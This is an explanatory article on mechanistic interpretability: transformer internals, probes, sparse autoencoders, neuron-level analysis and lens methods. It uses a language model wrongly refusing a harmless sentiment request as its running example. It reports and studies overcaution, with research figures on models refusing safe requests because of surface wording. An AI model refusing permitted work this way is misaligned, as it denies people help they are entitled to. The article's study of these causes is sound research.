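# Mechanistic interpretability: what fine-grained explanations can and cannot tell developers about a model's internals

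## What is a mechanistic explanation of a model?

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by identifying the internal parts that cause it and how those parts interact. Most of the work concerns large language models, the networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers write a training process that adjusts billions of numbers in the model until its outputs are good. The procedure the model uses to answer a question is a product of this training, not something a person wrote, and it is contained in those numbers. Anyone with a copy of the model can inspect every number, but it is hard to work out from them why the model gave a particular answer.

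Suppose a user asks a model to analyse the sentiment of the sentence "How to kill a person?" and the model declines. The request is harmless, since the user only wants to know whether the sentence sounds positive or negative. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) gives this prompt as an example of over-refusal, the tendency of safety-trained models to decline safe requests that resemble dangerous ones. A developer who receives the complaint will want to know why the model declined. Several different things could count as an answer, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of the model's internals.

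### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token in the prompt; in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the Meta model that Maskey and colleagues studied, each vector holds 4,096 numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. A layer never replaces a vector outright. It computes something from it and adds the result back, so that one running vector per token position persists from the bottom of the stack to the top. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues, in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), write the update at layer $\ell$ as follows, leaving out a rescaling step:

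$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream, and each layer adds to it twice. The first addition comes from attention, which moves information between positions. Each attention head computes a query, a key and a value for every position. It compares each position's query with the keys at that position and earlier ones, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted average of the values. This is how information about the earlier word "kill" reaches the last position in the prompt, where the answer will begin.

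The second addition comes from a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$ separately at each position. The matrix $W_1$ turns the vector $h$ into a much longer list with one entry per neuron. The nonlinear function $\sigma$ then transforms each entry separately (the original transformer set negative entries to zero), and $W_2$ turns the list back into a vector of the original length.

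After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a final matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities, the surrounding software picks a token, and the computation runs again with that token appended. A refusal starts when "Sorry" or "I can't" scores higher than the alternatives.

Because every layer only adds, the final vector is the sum of the original token vector and everything the heads and MLPs contributed. A researcher can therefore ask how much a given head raised the score of "Sorry", which makes transformers appealing to analyze. The analysis is a little complicated by the fact that the terms of the sum depend on one another, since each component computes its contribution from what the earlier ones added.

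The matrices in these formulas are weights. Training fixes them, and they are the same for every user and prompt. The residual stream, the attention proportions and the neuron outputs are activations, which the model computes afresh for each input. Editing a weight therefore changes the model for everybody, while a record of activations concerns one prompt. An explanation usually needs both. For example, it might say that a neuron was highly active on the sentiment request, which is a fact about activations, and that the neuron's outgoing connections raise the score of apologetic words, which is a fact about weights.

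### Four explanations of one refusal

*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) lists four ways of explaining a model, ordered from the outside in: behavioural, attributional, concept-based and mechanistic. Barez and colleagues use roughly the same order two years later. All four kinds of explanation apply to the refused sentiment request.

Developers get behavioural explanations by varying a model's input and observing its output. The classic test suite for wrong refusals is *XSTest* (Röttger et al., 2023). It has ten types of safe prompt that share vocabulary with unsafe ones, including figures of speech such as "kill time", safe targets such as weeds, definitions and historical events. A developer who runs it learns which kinds of harmless request the model refuses, and how often.

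Behavioural work can go further than counting. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, took harmful requests from a safety-training set and had OpenAI's GPT-4o strip out the harm while keeping everything else, so that instructions for breaking into a filing cabinet became instructions for opening one legally. A Llama 3 variant refused under 4% of these cleaned-up requests before safety training. After training on refusals alone, it refused all of them. When the training also rewarded ordinary helpful answers the figure was 71%, and it fell to 45% once rewording had removed most of the original detail. So the model had learned to refuse partly on the harmless wording that surrounded the harm. This is a causal finding, about training data and inputs, and the experiment needed no look at the network's interior. (The refusal counts rest on matching phrases such as "Sorry,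 I cannot", which is crude but probably adequate for differences this large.)

Input attribution assigns each part of one input a share of the responsibility for the output. Some methods use gradients, which measure how much the output would shift under a tiny change to each token's vector. Others delete or swap words. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) replaced words such as "kill" with words such as "love" in five safe *XSTest* prompts to measure how strongly the refusal depended on them. For the sentiment request, a developer would very likely learn that the refusal depended mostly on "kill", but would not learn what the network did with the word. The network might have treated "kill" as dangerous wherever it occurs, or it might have lost the information that the user had asked for a sentiment label.

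Attribution can also produce results that nobody knows how to use. *Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs* (2025) ranked the tokens behind false refusals and found that models from both the Qwen and Gemma families (made by Alibaba and Google) often react to "sneak", a plausible trigger, and to "ians", a word ending. More generally, Barez and colleagues point to studies in which different attribution methods gave substantially different explanations of the same prediction, and some methods were insensitive to the model's parameters. A method that highlights the same words when the network changes can hardly be explaining that network.

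To give a concept-based explanation, researchers start with an idea they already have, such as "this request is harmful", and look for it in the model's activations. They usually use a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property from the activations. They run many labelled prompts through the model, record the vector $h$ at some layer, and fit a direction $w$ and a constant $b$ so that $w \cdot h + b$ is high when the property is present and low when it is absent. They then test the probe on prompts they did not use for fitting. High accuracy means that the activations at that layer contain the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

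Maskey and colleagues trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on prompts from five tasks that included sentiment analysis, translation and code-breaking. The probes identified the task with 80% accuracy at the first layer and 99% by the sixth. Their accuracy at predicting whether the model would wrongly refuse or answer rose more gradually and peaked in the middle layers. This suggests that the network sorts requests by task before it computes whether to refuse.

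Another probe separated wrong refusals from justified ones almost perfectly from the first layer, but the three researchers doubt this result. The harmful prompts came from different datasets and used different words, so the probe may have detected surface wording. This seems the more likely explanation, because a network has computed so little by its first layer. Even a probe without this flaw shows only that the network contains the information, which it may never use.

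Xue and colleagues also found that harmless requests that the model refused lie closer in activation space to the cleaned-up training requests than those it accepted. This fits their account of over-refusal well, but the same limit applies because the result is a correlation.

A mechanistic explanation has to identify the parts of a model that produce a behavior and show that they cause it. Barez and colleagues require the analysis to engage with the model's internals and to support causal claims by intervening on them. For the sentiment request, the explanation might be that certain attention heads carry information about "kill" to the final position, and certain MLP neurons respond by adding a vector that raises the score of "Sorry". The causal evidence would be that the model answers when a researcher replaces those activations with ones from an answered prompt (activation patching). Maskey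 and colleagues' analysis of this kind suggests that refusals are spread over attention heads in the late layers, and that the heads differ from task to task. If that is right, a developer has specific places to intervene, but a repair for sentiment requests may do nothing for translation.

A mechanistic explanation also aims to cover more than one refusal. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) contrasts attribution methods, which are used to explain why a model made a particular decision, with mechanistic work, which aims to explain how a model solves a whole class of problems.

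### What the word "mechanistic" covers

In practice, people use the label more loosely than those two conditions allow. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, found four uses. The narrow technical use requires causal mechanisms that run through the network's intermediate representations. Their example is the induction head: given "ABABA", a model predicts "B" because some attention heads search for an earlier "A" while others attend to the token that followed it. The broad technical use covers any research that describes a model's internals, causal or not. The other two uses are cultural. The narrow one refers to work from a particular community, which grew up around AI safety and largely apart from the language researchers who were already studying similar questions. The broad one refers to all interpretability research, especially on language models.

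Some of this drift is an accident of history. Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" for a series of articles that began in 2020, to distinguish the study of circuits from other interpretability work. At the time, most machine-learning research concerned images, and most interpretability work highlighted influential pixels. When the study of circuits moved to language models, the term no longer distinguished it much, because language-model researchers already used probes and studied individual neurons.

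The refusal studies use the word "mechanistic" in different ways. Xue and colleagues apply it to their comparison of activations, which measures similarity without intervening on anything inside the network. Maskey and colleagues list probing among mechanistic methods, while Barez and colleagues consider a probe mechanistic only when someone intervenes using the direction found with it. None of these uses is exactly wrong, but a developer who sees the word in a title cannot tell from it how strong the evidence is.

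*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines mechanistic explanations more strictly, as explanations that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

- *Model-level* means that it concerns the neural network itself, as opposed to the product built around it. An assistant may also include tools, sampling rules or a separate safety filter. If the filter blocked the sentiment request, no account of the network's neurons will explain the refusal.
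- *Ontic* means that the things it mentions really exist. Ayonrinde and Jaburi imagine someone who explains that a pen fell because the aether pushed a bottle and the bottle pushed the pen. The story has causes in the right order, but there is no aether.
- *Causal-mechanistic* means that it goes step by step from cause to effect without gaps. "The cube is heavy because it is tungsten" mentions real atoms and gives no steps. The condition also rules out bare correlations, general laws and explanations by purpose, such as "the model refused in order to be safe".
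- *Falsifiable* means that some result could show it to be wrong. If a developer holds that a certain head carries "kill" to the final position, and disabling the head leaves the refusal untouched, the claim is in trouble.

The ontic condition is probably the hardest to meet. Much current work describes networks in terms of features, directions in activation space that researchers take to stand for concepts, but researchers can't observe features directly as they can neurons. Drawing on the philosophy of science, Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that if an explanation correctly predicts the activations at layer after layer and holds up under interventions, the things it posits are very likely to be at least approximately real. The strength of this argument depends on how demanding the predictions are, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that the tests researchers run in practice may be much too weak.

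Requiring an explanation to have no gaps is also very strict. Saphra and Wiegreffe discuss a similar proposal, that an explanation should cover the complete path from input to output, and note that it would exclude most early work in the field. Even the standard account of induction heads would fail, because it leaves out how the model recognises "ABABA" as a repeating pattern.

### Why a complete record explains so little

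For any network $f$ and input $x$, we can give an explanation with no gaps by writing down every multiplication and addition that produces the output $y$. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this trace the straightforward explanation and observe that it is a formal proof that $f(x) = y$. It arguably meets the letter of their definition of a mechanistic explanation, because it is about the model, its numbers are real, each step follows from the one before, and anyone can check it by recomputing. But for a model with eight billion weights, the trace would contain roughly eight billion multiplications per token, and a developer could spend years reading it without learning why the model declined to label a sentence.

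Besides being too long, a trace covers exactly one prompt. If the developer changes "kill" to "love", they need a new trace, and nothing in the old one shows which of its lines mattered. Ayonrinde and Jaburi tie understanding to compression: someone understands a set of observations when a shorter account lets them reproduce those observations or predict new ones. Shortness alone isn't enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original but no more enlightening. Sharkey and colleagues similarly define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal. A trace, however, predicts only an output the developer already had.

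Sharkey and colleagues cite a 2023 result on a small transformer that had learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. Researchers worked out that it used a Fourier transform, which roughly means that it turned the numbers into waves and combined the waves. This description leaves out nearly everything in the trace, but it also holds for sums that nobody has yet tried.

A useful explanation has to discard detail, but it is hard to know how much. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that no single answer exists, because the right level of detail depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who wants to make a crude intervention needs less detail than someone who wants to guarantee a model's performance, and someone who is scientifically curious has a different standard. Monitoring or steering a model may need only a rough account, whereas showing that a critical system is safe may require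 a very precise one. More precision is not always better, because an explanation at the finest scale captures a good deal of noise along with the signal.

The refused request illustrates this. A manager deciding whether to release the model needs a refusal rate, which *XSTest* provides. A developer assembling training data may need only the filing-cabinet result, which identifies the relevant data without describing neurons. Someone who wants to edit the network so that it labels sentences about killing but still refuses to plan a killing needs to know which parts of it contribute to which refusals. That knowledge is hard to get because, according to Barez and colleagues, it takes computing and researchers' time, makes experiments more complex and slows iteration.

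This argument is in some tension with another claim in the same paper, that a network's behaviour has one idealised explanation, which researchers try to recover. If there is one true account, it is odd that the best explanation should depend on who is asking. The two claims are compatible if purpose determines only how much of the true account to give. A developer may reasonably stop at "a few heads in the late layers" without describing individual neurons. But if different heads produce the behaviour, the explanation is wrong, however little detail the developer needed.

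## Which parts of a network should an explanation name?

Maskey and colleagues traced wrong refusals to attention heads in the late layers. Heads are convenient to name because the architecture defines their boundaries. But they are large, and a developer who knows that a head matters for refusals still doesn't know what information it passed along or what the MLP layers did with it. A more detailed explanation needs smaller parts, and researchers disagree about what those should be. Some name the network's existing neurons, while others name features, which they must first extract with a second network. A few split up the weights, or train unusual models whose parts are easier to tell apart.

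### Neurons that seem to do several jobs

Neurons were the obvious parts to start with. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 14,336 of them in each of its 32 layers, and a researcher can try to name one by collecting the texts on which it is most active. For many neurons, those texts have little in common. In a well-known example from an image model, one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, later described a neuron in a small language model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Such neurons are called polysemantic. If one of them is active on the refused sentiment request, a developer can't tell which of the things it responds to made it active.

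The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. In a space of $n$ dimensions, only $n$ directions can be at right angles to one another, but far more can be nearly so. A network can therefore give each feature its own direction even when it has many more features than neurons, but most features then involve several neurons, and most neurons take part in several features.

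A blog post, *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, gives a small example in which two neurons represent five concepts. Each concept, such as "dog" or "apple", is an arrow of length 1, and the five arrows are evenly spaced around a circle. A concept's reading is how far the current activations point along its arrow. When only "dog" is active, the reading is 1 for "dog", 0.31 for each of its two neighbours and −0.81 for each of the two arrows on the far side. A threshold is enough to remove those errors. But if "dog" and "heart" are active together and "apple" lies between them, their sum points exactly at "apple", which has a reading of 0.62, while "dog" and "heart" have readings of 0.19 each.

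Superposition works only when concepts seldom occur together. This is plausibly true of language, since any one sentence involves very few of the concepts a model has learned. Anthropic's researchers studied the idea in a tiny model that had to represent 400 features with 30 neurons. If features in large models also share neurons, most neurons are the wrong parts for an explanation to name.

### Learning a dictionary of features

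Researchers built sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to undo the overlap. An SAE is a second, much simpler network that they train on the activations of the first. Given a vector $x$ from the residual stream, it computes

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

Each row of $W_e$ belongs to one feature and measures how far $x$ points in a certain direction. The constant $b_e$ sets a threshold, and ReLU replaces every negative result with zero. The list $f$ is much longer than $x$. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used SAEs with eight features for every number in the vector, or 32,768 features for Llama's 4,096 numbers. Most entries of $f$ are zero on any given token. The second equation rebuilds the vector. Each column of $W_d$ is a feature's direction. To get $\hat{x}$, the equation multiplies each active feature's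 column by its entry in $f$, then adds the results and a constant.

Training adjusts the matrices to reduce a loss with two terms:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The squared error rewards an accurate copy of $x$. The sum penalises total feature activity, so that a few features have to do the work, and $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy to give up for that. (Researchers also have to limit the length of the columns of $W_d$. Otherwise training could lower the penalty for free by shrinking $f$ and stretching the columns.)

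This loss does not refer to meaning, so the features have to be labelled afterwards. A person or another model reads the texts on which a feature is most active and proposes a label. For the refused request, a developer might learn that the vector at the last position is largely a sum of "violent act", "request for a label" and "about to apologise". That would be much easier to read than 4,096 numbers, and the developer could then turn down "violent act" to see whether the model answers.

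An SAE describes the activations at one point in the network. It doesn't show how an MLP turned one set of features into another. A transcoder has the same two equations but a different target. It reads the MLP's input $x$ and learns to predict the MLP's output:

$$L = \lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - (W_d f + b_d) \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

A researcher can then replace the MLP with the transcoder and treat each feature as a neuron that is rarely active and, ideally, has a single function. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature that reads from one layer can also write to every later layer.

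With all of these methods, the developer explains an approximate copy. Arora and colleagues note that the copy leaves an uninterpreted error, and that features can split, so that one concept becomes several narrower ones, or absorb one another. In absorption, a general feature such as "violent act" might fail to activate on the word "kill" because a more specific feature covers that case. A developer who turned down the general feature would then miss the prompt that caused the complaint. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), raise the broader concern that circuits built this way may reflect the chosen abstraction as well as the model's own mechanism.

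Researchers have published SAEs for some Llama and Gemma models, but for any other model a developer must train them, usually one for each location in the network they want to study. If the developer fixes the refusals by further training, the SAEs still describe the model as it was before the fix.

### The return to neurons

Since late 2025, several groups have gone back to neurons. They work with a kind of neuron that differs a little from the textbook one, because current models mostly use gated MLPs. Each neuron has two input vectors, $g$ and $u$, and one output vector, $w$, all fixed by training. Its contribution to the residual stream is

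$$\mathrm{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x)\; w, \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

SiLU$(z)$ is close to $z$ when $z$ is large and positive, and close to zero when $z$ is large and negative, so $g$ works as a gate. The neuron adds almost nothing when the gate is closed. When it is open, $u \cdot x$ sets the size and sign of the activation, and the neuron adds or subtracts a multiple of $w$. Researchers call the two signs the neuron's poles, and often describe them separately because different inputs produce them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) treats a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on, with a fixed direction and an amount that varies from token to token.

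Arora and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons had put neurons at a disadvantage. Researchers had often treated each coordinate of the MLP's output as a unit. That output is the sum of all the neurons' contributions, and nothing in the architecture favors its coordinates being individually meaningful. The activations before the sum are more likely to be meaningful individually because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately.

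Arora and colleagues tested this with a grammar task in which Llama 3.1 8B has to continue "The parents" with "are" and "The parent" with "is". They let a chosen set of units run normally, froze all the others at their average values, and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained. They needed about 100 times fewer units when they used neuron activations instead of output coordinates. With a better method for choosing the neurons, about 200 preserved the behaviour almost perfectly, which made neurons comparable to SAE features. This weakens the argument that SAEs are needed because neuron circuits are too large. The experiment doesn't show what the 200 neurons mean, and verb agreement is a simple task.

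Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire made a much bolder claim in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata and Chris Olah had found the circuit that introduced superposition to the field, in which an image model's car feature appeared to spread into a set of dog neurons. They concluded that the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to read. Cammarata now considers this a mistake, because no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit that appears to store a feature this way.

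The neurons in the old image model's last layer had seemed to represent arbitrary mixtures of things. Cammarata retrained the model with later architectural improvements but the same size and training data, and found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly readable. In the smaller ones, a single neuron covered many kinds of car, while a larger model had a neuron for each kind. This is fairly direct evidence against superposition as the explanation for the mixtures in that model, since a shortage of neurons should have forced single neurons to represent unrelated things.

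For language models the evidence is less settled. Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs, while 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, by its most generous measure. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the earlier project assessed automatic explanations of whole neurons in an older model, while the new audit counts each pole separately. Better tools and changes in the models may explain much of the difference, but so may more lenient counting.

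Cammarata acknowledges that much depends on the threshold for counting an activation. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages, steam engines and technology of the period. Whether it has one function or several depends on how far down the list of activations a researcher reads and what they consider related. Cammarata uses the term "recursive generalisation" for the way a neuron acquires related responses during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron could easily think the mixture was arbitrary.

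### Testing whether neurons are readable

A companion paper published in November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, each layer holds many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The team first set the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations to zero on every pass through the model. The loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence seems to come from its strongest activations, which are also the easiest to describe.

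They then traced, for many different inputs, which earlier neurons drove each neuron and which later ones used its output, and grouped the resulting patterns into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron for Colorado, for example, also had a rare mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

In the last set of tests, AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron, and the team checked what could be predicted from the description alone. A judge model predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. This test was fairly easy because the comparison passages were random text, and a description that gets only the topic right can separate passages about Colorado from passages about anything else. A harder test was to disable a neuron and substitute activations predicted, token by token,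 from its description. This reversed 73% of the reversible damage, although only where the neuron was strongly active. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten billion tokens, which is difficult to do with a wrong description.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asked which texts these results rest on. The post lists inputs on which it would like to see the methods tried, among them gibberish, system prompts, jailbreaks and patterns that a model has to learn within the prompt. For a developer this objection matters a good deal. Complaints tend to come from unusual inputs, and a neuron that reliably means "Colorado" in ordinary prose may do something else in a prompt that somebody designed to confuse the model.

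Another reply is that larger models can need more neurons per token even when they need a smaller share of them. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) used the 2.9% rise in loss as a fixed limit and measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep per token to stay within it. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number rose with size in all four families of ordinary, non-expert models, though only by a factor of 1.4 in IBM's Granite. The Goodfire test also left one always-active expert untouched. With that expert included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, compared with the 7.8% that the companion paper's figure implies.

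These counts cover everything a model needs to predict ordinary text, and a particular behaviour can depend on far fewer neurons, as verb agreement did. Still, the counts make "clean" a slightly misleading word, because even if each part is readable, too many are involved in processing a single token for a person to read them all.

### One neuron, two Johns

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) ask what a neuron adds to the model's output when it fires, whereas earlier researchers mostly asked which inputs make it fire.

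Neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active on a prompt about a password-cracking tool and on a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it raises the score of the token "John", because the tool is called John the Ripper and tradition names the evangelist as John. Judged by these inputs alone, the neuron would look as arbitrary as the cat-and-car neuron. In the formula, its gate opens only when $u \cdot x$ is negative, so the activation is negative and the neuron contributes a multiple of $-w$, the direction that favours "John".

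A developer who looked this neuron up would probably not have learned that. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, published descriptions of every neuron in this Llama model, and the one for neuron 2760 doesn't mention John. It covers when the neuron is active and leaves out what the developer would want to know about the output.

In the cases they sampled, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron has only one output vector, so it always pushes in the same direction, or the exact opposite, when it is active. They found that this direction usually stands for one concept. A neuron can still have more than one reason to fire, as the John neuron does. A developer can explain why the model said "John" from the neuron's output alone, but needs the list of inputs to predict how switching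 the neuron off will affect other prompts.

The same work addresses two older objections to explaining models in terms of neurons. One was that a concept's representation changes from layer to layer, so what a researcher learns about one layer doesn't help with the next. Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. The other objection was that facts are spread over many neurons. This turned out to be largely true, since making the model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a researcher can still use them to see how the model recalls it, even if changing any single neuron wouldn't correct it.

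Neurons are the easiest parts for a developer to name. They need no second network, leave no reconstruction error, and can be recorded again after further training. Shone and Dunlap also report that neurons help auditors find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. Their main limitation is that they don't explain attention. A list of neurons can describe what the model did with the word "kill" once it reached the last position, but not why an attention head moved it there. If refusals depend partly on attention heads, a developer who names only neurons will miss part of the cause.

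### Splitting the weights, or training with fewer of them

Neurons and SAE features both describe activations. Parameter decomposition divides up the weights instead. It writes the network's weights as a sum of simpler components,

$$W = W_1 + W_2 + \dots + W_C$$

and searches for a split in which only a few components matter for any one input. Gao and colleagues point to two methods of this kind from 2025, attribution-based and stochastic parameter decomposition. The attraction for a developer is that weights are what a permanent repair has to change. An SAE might show that a "violent act" feature was active on the sentiment request. A successful decomposition would pick out the part of the weights that reacts to violent words, and the developer could test what happens without it. In return, the developer has to run a new optimisation over the model's own weights, and somebody still has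 to work out what each component does.

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small GPT-2-style transformers on Python code, setting all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which leaves little room to spread a concept across many neurons. On 20 simple coding tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

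One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects a quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the answer.

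Detailed explanations of a circuit can help developers predict a model's mistakes. One such circuit determines whether the model closes a Python list with one bracket or two. One head effectively averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, and a high average leads the model to close the list as if it were nested. This account predicts two mistakes. An extra opening bracket in an earlier comment should make the model close a flat list twice, and a very long nested list should dilute the average until the model closes it only once. Gao and colleagues tested both predictions, and the model made both mistakes. Few other explanations in the field have helped a developer find a fault before anyone had seen it.

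Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability, and the team had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Even in these small models, interpreting each circuit by hand took about a day of a researcher's time. The team doesn't expect anyone to train a leading model this way.

One proposal for explaining existing models is to use bridges, which are learned translations between the activations of an ordinary model and those of a sparse model trained to match it. In early trials, changing the sparse model's signal for quote type (single or double) and translating that change into the ordinary model's activations made the ordinary model much more likely to produce a single quote. A developer who used this method would still be explaining the sparse model, and would have to show that it works like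 the original.

### When the parts are readable and the behaviour is not

Some of the best evidence that readable neurons aren't enough comes from Arora's team, which helped to revive the use of neurons in explanations. The team, which includes several researchers from the AI research lab Transluce, asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Answering this takes two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The team's method returned 257 neurons for this question. The researchers then hand-picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups with names such as "Texas" and "say a capital".

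The groups mostly did what their names suggest. When the team suppressed the "Texas" neurons, the model named the capital of another state. Changing the strength of any group except "state" altered the model's top answer. On most of 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state. This is good causal evidence that the model goes through an intermediate step. But the 23 neurons in these groups are less than a tenth of the circuit, and the researchers chose them partly because they were easy to interpret. The six-group explanation leaves out the other 234, which also scored highly for their effect on the answer.

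Arora and colleagues concede that, even for their example of a question with a one-word answer, a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They call for better ways of grouping and describing neurons, and have since built ADAG, a system that automates much of this work. A refusal that depends on the wording of a whole conversation could well involve many more parts. Gao and colleagues expect that complex behaviour would produce extremely large circuits in sparse models too. They also allow that capable models may do some complex things in ways that have no simple description, in which case no choice of unit would help much.

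Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted its focus over the past year. The team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. It now gives more weight to work that could help with safety within about 18 months, such as monitoring models and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency, so the change doesn't settle whether neurons or features are the better units.

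## How is a behaviour traced to parts of the network?

A developer can't tell from a list of readable parts which of them produced a particular answer. To find out, researchers usually start by inspecting the network's intermediate states and guessing what it computed at each stage. They then test the guess by changing some of those states and observing the output. Inspection takes much less work than testing, but it is easy to trust its results too much.

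Two simple prompts can illustrate both. A model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". Somewhere between reading the landmark and producing the answer, the network must have retrieved the landmark's location.

### Reading intermediate states as words

Researchers call the final matrix, the one that produces the word scores, $W_U$. Nothing prevents them from applying it to a residual-stream vector from an earlier layer. This trick is the logit lens, which a pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, introduced in 2020. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, write it as

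$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, LN is the model's usual rescaling step, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The researcher gets a ranked list of words for every layer and every position in the prompt. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a browser tool for non-experts, shows "France" first and "Paris" third in the list for layer 20 at the word "Tower". So the network had retrieved something about the tower's location several words before it had to produce the answer.

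The logit lens relies on early layers using the same directions for the same words as the last layer does. That is a reasonable approximation near the end of the network and a poor one near the beginning. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for the difference with the Jacobian lens. Suppose a researcher nudges the vector at layer $\ell$ very slightly and records how the final-layer vector shifts, both at that position and at later ones. The Jacobian is the matrix of these responses. It varies from prompt to prompt, so the team, at Anthropic, averaged it over positions and a thousand prompts:

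$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad \mathrm{lens}(h_\ell)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The nudge happens at position $t$, and $t'$ is the same position or a later one. If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it was, the formula becomes the logit lens again. (An older alternative, the tuned lens, fits a map for each layer to predict the model's output. Gurnee and colleagues found that it tended to skip to the final answer, and the steps before the answer are usually what a developer wants to see.)

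On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the Jacobian lens returns "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. But the lens has only one direction per token, so "prompt injection" appears as two entries. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" also doesn't show how the three are related. Barez and colleagues report that the readouts are most informative between about 38% and 92% of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even in those layers, Gurnee and colleagues sometimes got top words they couldn't make sense of, and they don't know why.

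Averaging has a cost too, because an average of many Jacobians need not resemble any one of them. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, worked out what survives. For a direction $v$ of length 1, the strength of the averaged response is a product:

$$\lVert J v\rVert = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v)$$

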